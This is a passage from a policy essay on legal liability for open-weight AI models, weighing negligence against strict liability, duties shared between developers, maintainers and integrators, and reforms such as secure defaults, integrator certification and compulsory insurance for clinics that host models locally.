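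Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability but considers complete immunity for base models indefensible. A developer that skipped testing for hidden instructions, or knew about a serious weakness and told nobody, could be negligent even though it had no control over the hospital's server.

Developers can reply that they should not have to pay for "failing to do the impossible", which Nobel and colleagues explain as failing to build safeguards that nobody can remove into something designed for others to modify. This is a good reply to complaints about a removable filter, but a weaker one to complaints about the decision to release the model, because the developer could have tested it for longer, held back its most dangerous abilities or offered it only as a hosted service.

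The current rules may reward the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if it was open-weight rather than hosted, because a hosted service can log its use. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the most irreversible kind of openness "may carry the least legal risk". Publishing safety tests, by contrast, can give plaintiffs evidence.

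Liability also gives a developer less reason to prevent harm when the harm would exceed its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that can choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table shows the sum of each programme's cost and the expected cost of harm or liability, in millions of dollars, assuming that the developer cares only about money and can lose no more than its $5 billion.

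| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if the advanced programme counts as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

Society would do best with the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability the developer picks the basic one, because extra safety mostly prevents losses that the developer could never pay for. Under negligence it picks the advanced programme, which frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan rightly sees this as an advantage of negligence, but it depends on what the court demands. If the court accepted only the comprehensive programme as reasonable care, the developer would save money by buying the basic one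 and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that lawsuits are not enough and also calls for regulation before release.

### Whether liability would reduce open releases

If liability made developers stop publishing good open-weight models, hospitals that want to keep letters on their own machines would have to use hosted services or old weights.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that uncertain rules already put open developers at a disadvantage. A company that controls access to its model can show compliance more easily than one that has released its model openly and cannot control what happens to it afterward. This seems to conflict with Nobel and colleagues' view that open release may carry the least legal risk. Both could be right, because victims may find it hard to win a lawsuit under current law while developers still fear future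 rules.

Liability could hurt small developers most. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, warns that AI companies may be unable to buy liability insurance, in which case only the richest could cover their own losses. Nobel and colleagues likewise worry that a blunt rule would force out community projects and leave the market to large firms.

Bryan Choi, a law professor, thinks that giving something away doesn't justify legal immunity. In *Tainted Source Code* (2025), he compares free code with donated food. Traditional common law gave no special treatment to charities that handed out tainted food, though legislatures later gave donors limited protection. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi applies the same reasoning to AI models and traces the idea of an open-source exception to a discredited theory that charities should be immune from lawsuits.

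Comparing a developer to a food bank is helpful but limited, because a food bank can inspect its tins before handing them out, whereas a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Food donation laws that protect honest donors but not reckless ones would carry over well. A developer could get similar protection if it tested its model properly, published the results and warned users about known faults.

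In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that commercial distributors should bear liability in proportion to their role, and cites a proposal from the R Street Institute, a think tank, to give developers of low-risk models broad protection. This approach would spare a university group that publishes a small medical model for free. Gomes also warns that restricting open models could push people towards unsupervised tools. The evidence for this comes largely from chip smuggling and employees' use of forbidden chatbots, so it is of little use in predicting how developers would respond to a duty of reasonable care.

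Nobody yet knows how many open-weight releases a given rule would prevent. A duty to test for common attacks and disclose known faults would probably prevent few, because serious developers already do much of this. Strict liability for everything users do might well stop any company with money to lose from releasing open-weight models.

### The case for maintainers and integrators

Maintainers and integrators are often better at security than their customers, and their choices affect many organisations at once. They decide whether the software requires a login, whether it logs activity, and which settings apply if an administrator clicks through the setup without reading it.

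Default settings may matter in court. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a scenario in which a company has built filters and rate limits but leaves them off by default to make the product easier for new users. After a vulnerable user is harmed, lawyers attack the product's design, and internal emails about the trade-off look terrible to a jury. A maintainer that left out a login to make installation easier could face a similar argument.

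The main objection is that many maintainers earn nothing from the software. Making volunteers pay for leaks at hospitals they have never heard of would lead reasonable people to stop volunteering. Ramakrishnan raises a related problem with American product liability law, under which everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product. If that law covered non-commercial releases, a hobbyist who built a free application on a defective model might have to pay along with the model's developer.

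But being unpaid doesn't excuse every omission. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum complained that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while denying responsibility for them, and that people had come to treat bugs as inevitable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits her argument for machine learning. Some bugs are inevitable, but developers can still disclose serious ones in the release notes, and it is fair to expect that warning even from a volunteer.

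An integrator has a much weaker claim to leniency because it charges for its skill, sees the hospital's network and can refuse the job if the hospital won't pay for basic security. It should be responsible for the server's settings until handover, and it should not hand over a system that the hospital cannot run.

### Shared duties with a legal minimum

No single party can supply every safeguard, and lawsuits come only after someone has been hurt. These are the arguments for giving each party duties in advance and having a regulator set minimum requirements for each.

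Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, defends a version of this in *Responsibility follows control*. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify that their cars meet official standards, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Under his division, the clerk would be responsible for the fraud, and the hospital for failing to notice forty similar letters.

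Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Ordinary fraud and product failures would not count as catastrophic harm. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition.

Sharing duties can bring back the problem of many hands, because four organisations that share a task may all leave it undone. Hospitals have the same problem when patients move between departments, and they deal with it by naming one doctor in charge. A regulator could likewise require that one named party be responsible for each safeguard at each stage. Patients should still be able to claim full compensation from any party at fault, so that they don't have to work out how the contracts divide responsibility.

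Buytaert also fears rules that only the largest laboratories can meet. Any minimum requirements should therefore be short and practical. It would be reasonable to require a hospital to restrict access to its server and install urgent fixes, but not to require it to audit 15 trillion tokens of training data.

Minimum security requirements matter most for deployers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. For example, a clinic might be able to pay at most €200,000 after a leak that would cost its patients €2 million. Spending €5,000 a year on security would cut the annual chance of a leak from 1.5% to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected harm by €20,000 a year but the clinic's own expected payments by only €2,000, so a clinic that considered only its own finances would not spend the money. Raising the damages would not change this, because the clinic could not pay more. A rule requiring the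 precaution before the server goes live would work better.

### Proposals for reform

The login example suggests that **secure defaults** offer the most benefit for their cost. The EU will require them for commercial software from December 2027. For free software, hospitals and public buyers could refuse to install anything that opens to a network without a login, and could help pay to add one. Administrators will switch some defaults off, but they will have to do it deliberately.

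Sending security notices to downloaders would also be cheap. Buytaert describes how Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Ollama's maintainer published its fix for CVE-2026-7482 without such a warning. Model repositories could let people leave an email address when they download weights, and developers could use the list to announce, for example, a hidden instruction that reliably hijacks the model. This would extend the developer's accountability horizon by one step, and an integrator would have to pass the notice on to its customers. Organisations would still have to install the fixes themselves, and many are slow to patch.

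The argument for certifying integrators is that a clinic cannot easily tell a good one from a bad one. Many countries already license electricians and gas fitters for the same reason. An inspector could check that an integrator sets up logins, separates patients' records by role, tests the filters and leaves the customer with a maintenance plan. The risk is that the certificate would be expensive and prove only that a firm's paperwork was in order on the day of the inspection. Random checks on finished installations would give better evidence. Regulators could begin with health and legal work, where leaks do the most damage.

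Insurance could solve part of the small clinic's problem. If an insurer covered the whole €2 million, a fair premium would be €30,000 a year without the security measures and €10,000 with them, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. The clinic would then have good reason to spend the €5,000 on those measures. But it would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because its expected payments without insurance are only €3,000 a year. Lawmakers would have to make cover compulsory, as they do for drivers, or hospitals could require it from the clinics they share records with.

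The insurance market may not be ready for compulsory cover. According to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, the insurance-data company Verisk issued forms in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The blog also mentions specialist cover from Armilla, launched in 2025, which requires continuing assessments of the model's quality. Insurers would probably find it easier to price the risk of a data leak through a hospital's open port than the risk of someone misusing a general-purpose model, because they have years of experience with data breaches. Compulsory cover could therefore start with data leaks.

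Privacy regulators could change their advice without any new law. CNIL prefers local systems but doesn't weigh the risk of an unsecured server. A stranger who copies patients' letters from such a server violates their privacy at least as badly as a provider that keeps the letters for 30 days. A regulator that recommends local hosting should publish a list of minimum security measures alongside the recommendation, and tell firms that cannot meet them to use a hosted service under a suitable contract or hire someone who can.

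This comparison would fit naturally in the impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for large-scale health data. The hospital would describe how letters might leak from its own server and from the best available hosted service, who would notice a leak, and who could stop it. The estimates would be rough, and a manager who had already decided to self-host could skew them. But before downloading the model, the hospital would have to name the person who will install the patches, and a clinic with no such person would realize this in time to choose something else.
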